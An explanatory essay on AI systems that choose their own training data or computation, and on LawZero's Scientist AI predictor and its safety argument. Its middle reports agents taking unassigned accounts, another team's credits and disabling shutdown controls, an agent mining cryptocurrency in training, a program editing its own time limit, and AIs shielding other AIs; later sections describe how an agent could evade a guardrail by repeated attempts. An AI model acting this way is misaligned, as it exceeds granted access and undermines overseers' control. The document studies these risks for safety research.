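Later systems changed the reward and the source of the exercises. R-Zero uses separate copies of a model to write and solve questions. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero's performance stops improving after a few rounds. Agent0 gives the solver tools, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that the reward for writing questions depends partly on tool calls. Agent0's developers therefore made acting part of what the system is rewarded for when it chooses its training data.

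Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the human text too. Two networks start with random settings. The generator writes short programs for a very simple computer, and the learner predicts the programs' output one byte at a time. The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but this has the same weakness as the noisy television, since random bytes would earn the reward. They instead reward output that would change the learner's settings in a similar direction to its recent training. Random bytes score poorly because they don't change the settings in any consistent direction.

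The learner became better at predicting text, images, speech and music that it had never trained on. Sampling programs from a fixed distribution that favours short ones, as Solomonoff's formula does, gave much slower improvement. The trained generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while the researchers estimate that fixed sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds. But all the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and a generator of artificial grammars designed by people did better on text and code.

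Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by splitting the value of data into two parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

L is the loss and N is the size of the model. D_c is the amount of information about a particular world, such as its history or its words for things, and D_u is the amount of structure common to many worlds, such as repetition. The other letters are constants. Self-practice increases D_u but leaves D_c unchanged. The researchers conclude that facts about a particular world must come from interacting with that world. So a system that had learned everything it could from its own programs would still make errors that only outside data could reduce.

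### A model that writes its own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a language model to choose how it learns information it is given. A model with 7 billion parameters receives short passages of factual text and writes a "self-edit" for each one, such as a list of the passage's implications. A training program adjusts a copy of the model on this text, then tests the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The reward depends on how many questions the copy answers correctly. SEAL samples five self-edits for each passage and makes the most successful one more likely.

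The table gives the share of questions answered correctly after the model learned one passage at a time, or 200 passages together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

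Rewriting the passage helped far more than repeating it, and training the model to rewrite it well added another 7.3 points in the single-passage test. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose training settings and ways of altering examples for visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. The test used only eight puzzles, all selected because a model of that size could solve them with suitable settings.

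SEAL is slow because each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test. Two rounds of training with 50 passages require 500 tests, or about four to six hours if run one after another. SEAL also gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones.

SEAL is an agent in the sense used here, because training selects its outputs for their effect on its own later answers. But the reward covers only one update. A self-edit that made the model better at learning future passages would get no credit for that improvement, just as a one-step curious agent gets no credit for starting to build a telescope. *Third Eye* (2026) compares an update's immediate value with its value after the model makes another update.

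*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that learns a stream of passages in order. The model chooses which of its own layers to adjust, and its reward is its accuracy on the current passage minus a penalty for forgetting earlier ones. The stated objective sums this reward over the whole stream, which should favour updates that help later learning. But training compares the options for each passage only by their immediate reward, so it rewards the model for keeping what it has learned, but not directly for preparing to learn more.

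People supply the questions in SEAL's main experiment. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own, so that it could learn from text without prepared questions. Its outputs would then affect both the training data and the test. A model rewarded for its score on its own questions could write easy ones, much as a video model can reduce its loss by making its own targets easier to predict.

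### Choosing what to compute

More computation can improve a decision without any new data. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, 1991) treats each possible calculation as an action with an expected value. A calculation is worth running if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the value of the time it takes.

In the earlier umbrella example, carrying the umbrella causes 3 units of inconvenience, getting soaked causes 10, and the probability of rain is 0.5. Suppose the owner has old weather records instead of a barometer. A calculation from these records predicts correctly whether it will rain 80% of the time. A second calculation is equally accurate and has independent errors. Each takes time worth 0.4 units. Like the barometer, the first calculation reduces the expected inconvenience from 3 units to 2.5, and it is worth running because this reduction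 of 0.5 is more than the 0.4 units of time it takes.

If the first calculation points to rain, the second is useless, because even a result pointing to dry weather would only return the probability of rain to 0.5, and the owner would still take the umbrella. If the first points to dry weather, the second is worth doing, because it could show that leaving the umbrella behind is a mistake. It then reduces the expected inconvenience from 2 units to 1.36, and this reduction of 0.64 is larger than the 0.4 units of inconvenience from doing the calculation.

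Working out which calculation to run also takes time, and a program could go on doing that forever. Russell and Wefald avoided this by estimating the value of each calculation as if the program would act immediately afterwards. Their method shows how to use a limited amount of computation, and it can also estimate the value of having more. If the owner had time for only one calculation and it pointed to dry weather, a computer fast enough to run the second as well would be worth up to 0.64 units. A program that only chooses between calculations can't buy that computer, but one that can place orders has a reason to buy it if the price is low enough.

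### A machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested an extreme case, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. A machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers, because they would make it more likely to succeed.

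The argument applies only to a machine that can act on the world and whose goal doesn't penalize using resources. Suppose its present computers give it a 99% chance of finding a proof, and taking over every power station would raise this to 99.5%. If its only goal is to find a proof, it would take over the power stations. If the goal also included a large enough penalty for using extra resources, as in Russell and Wefald's calculation, it would stop at 99%.

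The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

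The proof shows that solving this problem took far less than the whole Earth's resources, so the most vivid part of the story no longer applies. It provides little evidence about the rest of the argument, because Claude had a mathematician guiding it, which is very different from a machine that pursues a single unlimited goal with free access to the world. To test Minsky's idea, researchers would need to know what a system does when it needs more computers and could get them without permission.

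Once a proof has been checked, there is also little reason for a machine to keep working on it, since more computing power would hardly increase anyone's confidence in the answer. Most sciences lack such a check. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A system working on a disease would therefore benefit more from laboratories and patients' data than from faster computers alone. The paper describes a division of work in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps track of what each result means for each hypothesis.

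### How often agents take resources

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, measured how often language-model agents take much smaller versions of the shortcuts Minsky worried about. They gave ten models seven office tasks on a simulated computer. In one, the agent had to submit a training job for graphics processors (GPUs) before a deadline, and could use a higher-privilege account that nobody had assigned to it. In another, a team was running out of cloud credits, and the agent could take another team's credits without the required approval. Other shortcuts included disabling the controls that would shut a machine down.

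Each task also had an official route. The researchers varied the conditions and ran each model three times in every version of every task. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The conditions made a large difference:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but the task is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
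| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The agents rarely took a shortcut that didn't help, even when they were free to. They took shortcuts most often when they couldn't finish the task any other way. This suggests that usefulness affects their choices, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But the benchmark also counts permitted shortcuts, so the 5.1% figure is not a rate of rule-breaking.

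The results also varied between models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route was blocked in the credits task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Three tasks, including the credits task, produced 73 cases. The other four, including the GPU task, produced 13 in 960 runs.

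A review of the agents' actions confirmed 83 cases, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent long-term planning against users, but the tasks were short and companies have since released more capable models. The benchmark measures whether agents take resources to finish a job. It doesn't test whether they would take resources to become better predictors, because they had no opportunity to improve their own learning.

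There are few published cases of agents taking computing power during training. The clearest is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on ROME, an agent trained by reinforcement learning by a team linked to Alibaba. After a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team found that ROME had opened a connection to an outside machine and used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Neither was part of its tasks. The case shows that an agent in training can misuse the computers it runs on, but the mining took computing power away from training, so it isn't an example of a system gathering resources in order to learn.

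A 2024 case from Sakana AI is closer to Minsky's story, although it didn't happen during training. The company's AI Scientist, a program that runs machine-learning experiments, reached a time limit and tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiment faster. More computing time would have helped the program finish its task, and it could edit the file that set the limit.

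### Pressure on developers

Many of the arguments for giving systems more choices are about what people want. Gwern expects customers to prefer agents. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that developers will have used all public human text by 2028, which gives them a reason to build models that generate their own training data. Karnofsky had considered whether programmers might build agents to gain power before their rivals. He answered that such programmers would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

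These pressures could turn every predictor into an agent even if no predictor ever favoured an output for the resources it would bring. To find pressure inside a system, we have to keep its design fixed and check whether its training or search favours such outputs. SEAL's training can't favour such outputs, because no self-edit can bring in another passage or a faster computer.

A small change to the design could alter this. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects data or improves the code around the model, but both SEAL and this later study allow only training text and settings. If developers removed that restriction but kept SEAL's reward, a self-edit that downloaded ten more articles on the passage's subject would probably lead to more correct answers, so training would make such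 downloads more common.

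## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no stake in outcomes

SEAL's designers limited its choices by restricting what a self-edit could contain. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, goes further with a design called Scientist AI, in which the trained predictor doesn't choose actions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists.

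The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument for its safety in July 2026. Its predictor takes a question and outputs a probability. A scaffold of ordinary code submits the questions and selects which answers to release.

### Separating claims from facts

Most text records what somebody said, which may be false or self-serving. A language model trained to continue such text learns to repeat common claims, and it may also pick up the writers' motives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs.

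Each record in Scientist AI's training data is labelled as either a fact or a "communication act". Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded only as something a certain source said at a certain time. If a company announces that its product is safe, for example, the company is recorded as having said so. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling program must do but don't supply the program.

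The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a prior P₀ and updating on the whole dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question and x is the context. Suppose 90% of similar products are safe, and companies announce that a product is safe 99% of the time when it is and 95% of the time when it isn't. The announcement raises the probability that this product is safe only to 90.4%. If an independent laboratory passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, a pass then raises the probability further, to 98.9%. A thousand copies of the company's press release would add almost nothing, although they would make an ordinary language model more likely to write that the product is safe.

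A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that could bear on a question. If the question is whether the product will injure someone, it might propose that the casing melts in hot weather. If the predictor gives this a probability of 30%, and puts the risk of injury at 20% if the casing melts and 1% if it doesn't, the combined answer is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 6.7%. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals, so the predictor gets practice at judging facts that aren't stated directly in any record.

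Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than claims alone, because a single fact can account for what many people say. They suggest testing this assumption by inspecting what the Explainer proposes and checking whether the predictor's answers about the truth of X fit its answers about who claimed X.

As the last check, the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm if the scaffold releases an answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail then compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the two estimates. If releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. A scaffold can use the same check to block another AI system's actions.

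### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training never favours or disfavours a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. This applies to the loss, the updates and the choice among saved versions. The predictor can still train on questions about consequences. For example, training can penalise it for misjudging how a forecast would affect attendance at Saturday's market, but not for giving a forecast that keeps people away.

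Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using symmetry. Swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Any predictor has a mirror image, whose predictions for heads match the original's predictions for tails, and vice versa. Training is consequence-invariant if it gives both predictors the same loss and makes corresponding updates equally likely. A loss with a bonus for heads would fail this test.

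They prove that the Bayesian posterior has this symmetry and argue, more informally, that a loss rewarding preferred outcomes must break it. Exactly how the practical rule relates to the mathematical definition remains an open question.

### The random walk

An example in the paper shows how symmetry can prevent steering. A walker moves one step left or right along a number line. Before each step, the predictor publishes the probability that the walker will go right. Any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true probability, so honesty alone doesn't prevent the predictor from steering.

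Reflecting the line about 0 swaps left and right. If a predictor is unchanged by this reflection, its forecast of a step to the right from position z must equal its forecast of a step to the left from −z:

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

To steer the walker to position 5, the predictor has to push right from everywhere below 5. To steer it to the centre, it has to push right from the left side and left from the right side:

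| Walker's position | Forecast of "right" when steering to 5 | Forecast of "right" when steering to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The first strategy breaks the equation. If the forecast at −3 is 0.75, the forecast at 3 has to be 0.25, which pushes the walker away from 5. The forecast at 0 must be 0.5, since 0 is its own reflection.

The second strategy satisfies the equation, so the symmetry doesn't rule it out. Under these forecasts, the walker would spend about 78% of its time within one step of the centre. Without steering, it would be about eight steps from the centre on average after 100 steps. A predictor could also push the walker outwards on both sides, which would drive it far from the centre without favouring either direction.

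In a second version, the positions form a circle and the walker starts at a random place. No position is special, so a symmetric predictor can't steer towards any of them. The protection therefore depends on the outcome having equally probable mirror images, which many harms probably lack. A power cut in every city, for example, has no obvious harmless counterpart with the same prior probability.

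The example also assumes that the finished predictor is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues require symmetry only from the training process, because a network that starts with random settings will almost certainly not be symmetric. Symmetric training could still produce a predictor that steers to 5. If the starting settings favoured neither direction, a predictor that steers to −5 would be equally likely. Showing that both are improbable requires a different argument.

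### A bound on dangerous predictors

That argument begins with a harm chosen by the designers, such as an AI system escaping human control. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of this harm above a set limit, compared with never releasing an answer. The central theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

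Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands of loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band.

Suppose that at most two in a million predictors in any band are dangerous at the start, and that training multiplies the fraction by at most 50. Then at most one in 10,000 predictors in any band is dangerous after training. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than that. This is the whole proof, and most of the difficulty lies in justifying the numbers:

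| Step in the safety argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| The bound holds if training raises the dangerous fraction by at most C_bad | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |
| The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

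The argument that R_shell is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The appendix uses a geometric argument instead of an independence assumption. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, 1% of the squared error falls in those 100 on average. If serious harm requires 10% of the squared error to fall there, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of dangerous predictors below 10⁻³¹³.

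These tiny numbers depend on the errors being spread in this way. A single mistaken belief, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", could cause all 10,000 errors. The dangerous fraction might then be closer to 1 in 100 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues accept that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions that the loss hardly penalises. Neural networks reuse calculations for many questions, so shared errors seem likely.

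C_bad may be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. To check for this, researchers could test whether gradients or other quantities that guide training help identify dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. They could also search a band directly. Finding many dangerous predictors there would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding few would not confirm it. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers cannot estimate the dangerous fraction among accurate ones by simple sampling.

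The assumption about the posterior also needs checking, because a limit on each answer doesn't limit the combined effect of a long series. If each of 20 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4, all of them would pass a guardrail with a limit of 0.5. Together they could raise the probability of harm from 1 in 100,000 to about 3%. The bound also relies on the posterior to determine what is dangerous, so it wouldn't cover a danger that the posterior didn't reflect, whether because of missing data or malign hypotheses. Nor does it cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or questions designed to fool the predictor.

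### Publishing a forecast as an intervention

Scientist AI treats a published answer as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a crowd at the market if someone set the published forecast to q, rather than just the probability of a crowd. In the earlier example, the answers are 0.1 for q = 0, 0.5 for q = 0.5 and 0.9 for q = 1. Training scores each answer separately, and the effect of publishing an answer never changes how training updates the predictor. Training therefore doesn't reward the predictor for making the market predictable.

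The scaffold then looks for a forecast that remains correct after publication, here 0.5. If several do, someone has to write a rule for choosing among them. In the bank example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to pick the one with the least predicted harm, presumably 10%. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the design, suggests choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that leaves the most uncertainty about the future, presumably 60%.

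When no forecast stays correct, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the one with the smallest mismatch. In the intensive care example, that forecast is again exactly 70%, which leaves the patients without extra care. The guardrail wouldn't block it if the patients would also go without extra care when the forecast was withheld. Bengio and colleagues warn that their analysis assumes withholding is the safe choice, so a hospital would need a different rule.

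Fornasiere and colleagues describe ensuring accurate answers to these "what if" questions as an open problem. One proposal is to create small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the training data. These would be experiments, but people would set them up.

### Can the whole system still gather information?

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a case in which two theories fit all past observations equally well. The predictor averages their forecasts and has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between the theories. A system that never gathered information would be a poor scientist, but Bengio and colleagues argue that the system around a passive predictor can still search databases or run simulations. The scaffold or a person can choose these steps under explicit rules, and the predictor receives the results as context for its next answer.

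This reply works for a scaffold with a fixed list of searches. But the paper also allows a learned component to choose the tools, provided that it is trained to improve the predictor's training objective. Such a component selects outputs for their effects, so it is an agent, even if a very limited one. What it learns to seek depends on how developers measure the improvement.

The objective is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior. Suppose the program has read one barometer, and the evidence supports an 80% chance of rain, but the program outputs 0.7 because it is short of computation. It can do more calculation, which would correct the mistake, or read a second barometer, which would leave its answer 0.1 away from the new posterior:

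| Tool call | Squared gap from the posterior | Expected squared error against the weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| More calculation | 0 | 0.16 |
| Second barometer | 0.01 | 0.128 |

A component scored on the gap between its prediction and the posterior would choose the calculation, because the barometer would not improve its score. If it were scored against the weather instead, it would choose the barometer. The ideal objective therefore removes much of the pressure to gather data. It still gives some credit for data that make the posterior easier to calculate, such as a document that states the answer.

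In practice, developers can't measure the gap because calculating the exact posterior is intractable. They could measure error on recorded outcomes instead, but that would again reward reading the barometer. LawZero intends to train the predictor by removing inconsistencies among its answers, and a score based on consistency might avoid this problem.

Even the ideal objective rewards computation. If an available tool could rent faster processors, training would favour renting them whenever they brought the answer closer to the posterior. The paper limits this by allowing a tool call only if it reduces error on the current question, so training would not favour working over ten questions to acquire a computer for later use. But the trained component would still rent one that helped immediately, unless the developers left that tool off the list or the guardrail blocked it.

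### Data from after release

Second, a predictor's forecasts could influence later training through the data, because Bengio and colleagues allow later datasets to include what happened after people used an earlier predictor. These records can be especially useful because each pairs a published forecast with what followed, much like the result of an experiment.

Adding the records to the training data doesn't by itself select for steering. If a false forecast of 0.5 led the weather service to install another barometer, the next predictor would have better data, but it would not inherit the habit of making false forecasts if it started from random settings. Even if developers copied the old settings to save time, training on the new records would push the forecast back towards what the evidence supported.

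Selection for steering could return when developers compare versions of the system. Suppose one version publishes a forecast of 1 for the markets in half of all towns, and these markets are crowded 90% of the time. Another version publishes 0.5 in the remaining towns, where markets are crowded half the time. The first version's expected squared error is 0.10, and the second's is 0.25. Developers who kept the version with the lower error would be selecting for steering, much as population-based training did in the two-target test.

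They could avoid this by retraining both versions on the records from all the towns and testing them on the same new records. Each could then learn that a forecast of 1 leads to a crowd 90% of the time and that a forecast of 0.5 leads to one half the time. With equal numbers of towns, both would have an expected error of 0.17, so neither would benefit from having made its own markets predictable. The paper rules out selecting future predictors by the outcomes of deployment but doesn't describe a procedure like this for comparing designs.

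Customers could also select among versions of the predictor. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. If companies kept whichever version interrupted their agents least often, they would favour versions that underestimate harm, and no rule about LawZero's own training could prevent this.

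### Objections to the design

The hardest objection to answer is that passive records can fail to show what causes what. Records of a motor's temperature and vibration, for example, can't show which one affects the other, and relabelling the records doesn't help. If the posterior gives each direction a probability of one half, the predicted average vibration under do(X = 1) is 0.4, but the true figure is either 0.8 or 0. The predictor would represent its uncertainty accurately, but an engineer couldn't use it to determine whether the heater was safe.

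Scientist AI can learn from experiments that other people have recorded, which cover a great deal of science. For a new question, someone has to run a new experiment. If a scaffold chooses each experiment by its expected information gain, the complete system becomes a curious agent much like those in the earlier mazes, though its criterion would be visible in the code. The design moves the choice of experiments out of the predictor, but a system meant for research still has to make that choice.

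Another objection is that companies will prefer more capable agents. Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor loses no information that an ordinary language model has. In principle, it could recover the probability of the next word by adding up the probabilities of every continuation that starts with that word. They haven't tested whether a real predictor would keep this ability. The design also has disadvantages that a language model doesn't, since its developers have to label the data, train the model from scratch and accept that it will sometimes decline to answer.

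Steven Byrnes's argument that discovery requires choosing thoughts for a purpose also applies here. The Explainer makes those choices, and Fornasiere and colleagues give their version of it, called the generator, more freedom than the predictor. They compare the arrangement to a reliable checker verifying an untrusted mathematician's proofs. The comparison works well for false statements, because the predictor can reject a bad explanation, but less well for omissions. If nobody proposes that the casing might melt, the predictor may never evaluate that risk carefully.

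Selling a guardrail makes it easier for LawZero to compete, because it doesn't have to build the most capable agent. But the guardrail still has to be able to evaluate the plans of the agents it checks. If it often can't distinguish harmful plans from harmless ones, it will either block useful work or need a looser limit on risk.

A third dispute is about what counts as an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, the range of available actions and goal-directedness. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this standard, a classifier trained in the usual way has no goal, but a classifier that gives one class double weight has a preference. If a tumour has a 30% probability and missed tumours count double, the best output is 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Critics can reasonably object that this program is biased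 but isn't an agent in any useful sense. It doesn't choose 46% for its effects, and more data or influence would be of no use to it during training.

The opposite relabelling matters more for safety. A neutral classifier can become part of an agent as soon as other code acts on its answers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor isn't. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. An agent that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, if the errors are independent. The safety bound doesn't cover this case, because the agent's search finds isolated errors and doesn't need the predictor to make a coordinated series of them.

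*AI Safety* describes Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls. This fits the evidence better than treating the predictor as a complete solution. For example, limiting how many plans an agent may submit would help with repeated attempts even if the predictor stayed the same.

### What LawZero has built so far

By late November 2026, LawZero had not published test results for a Scientist AI. The one experimental paper listed on its *Research* page tested ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy.

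The models could also learn from examples to distinguish dropout from random noise. Developers have used dropout, which switches off parts of a network, during training, and they sometimes add random noise when a model is in use. A model might therefore be able to recognise when it is in training. An inner optimiser that behaved well only during training would need that ability, so the result is relevant to LawZero's safety argument, but it doesn't show whether Scientist AI's training would produce such an optimiser.

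In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a cheaper early experiment, in which researchers further train an existing language model with relabelled data and the new objective. Comparing the retrained model with the original would give the first direct evidence of whether the method makes answers more accurate or safer.
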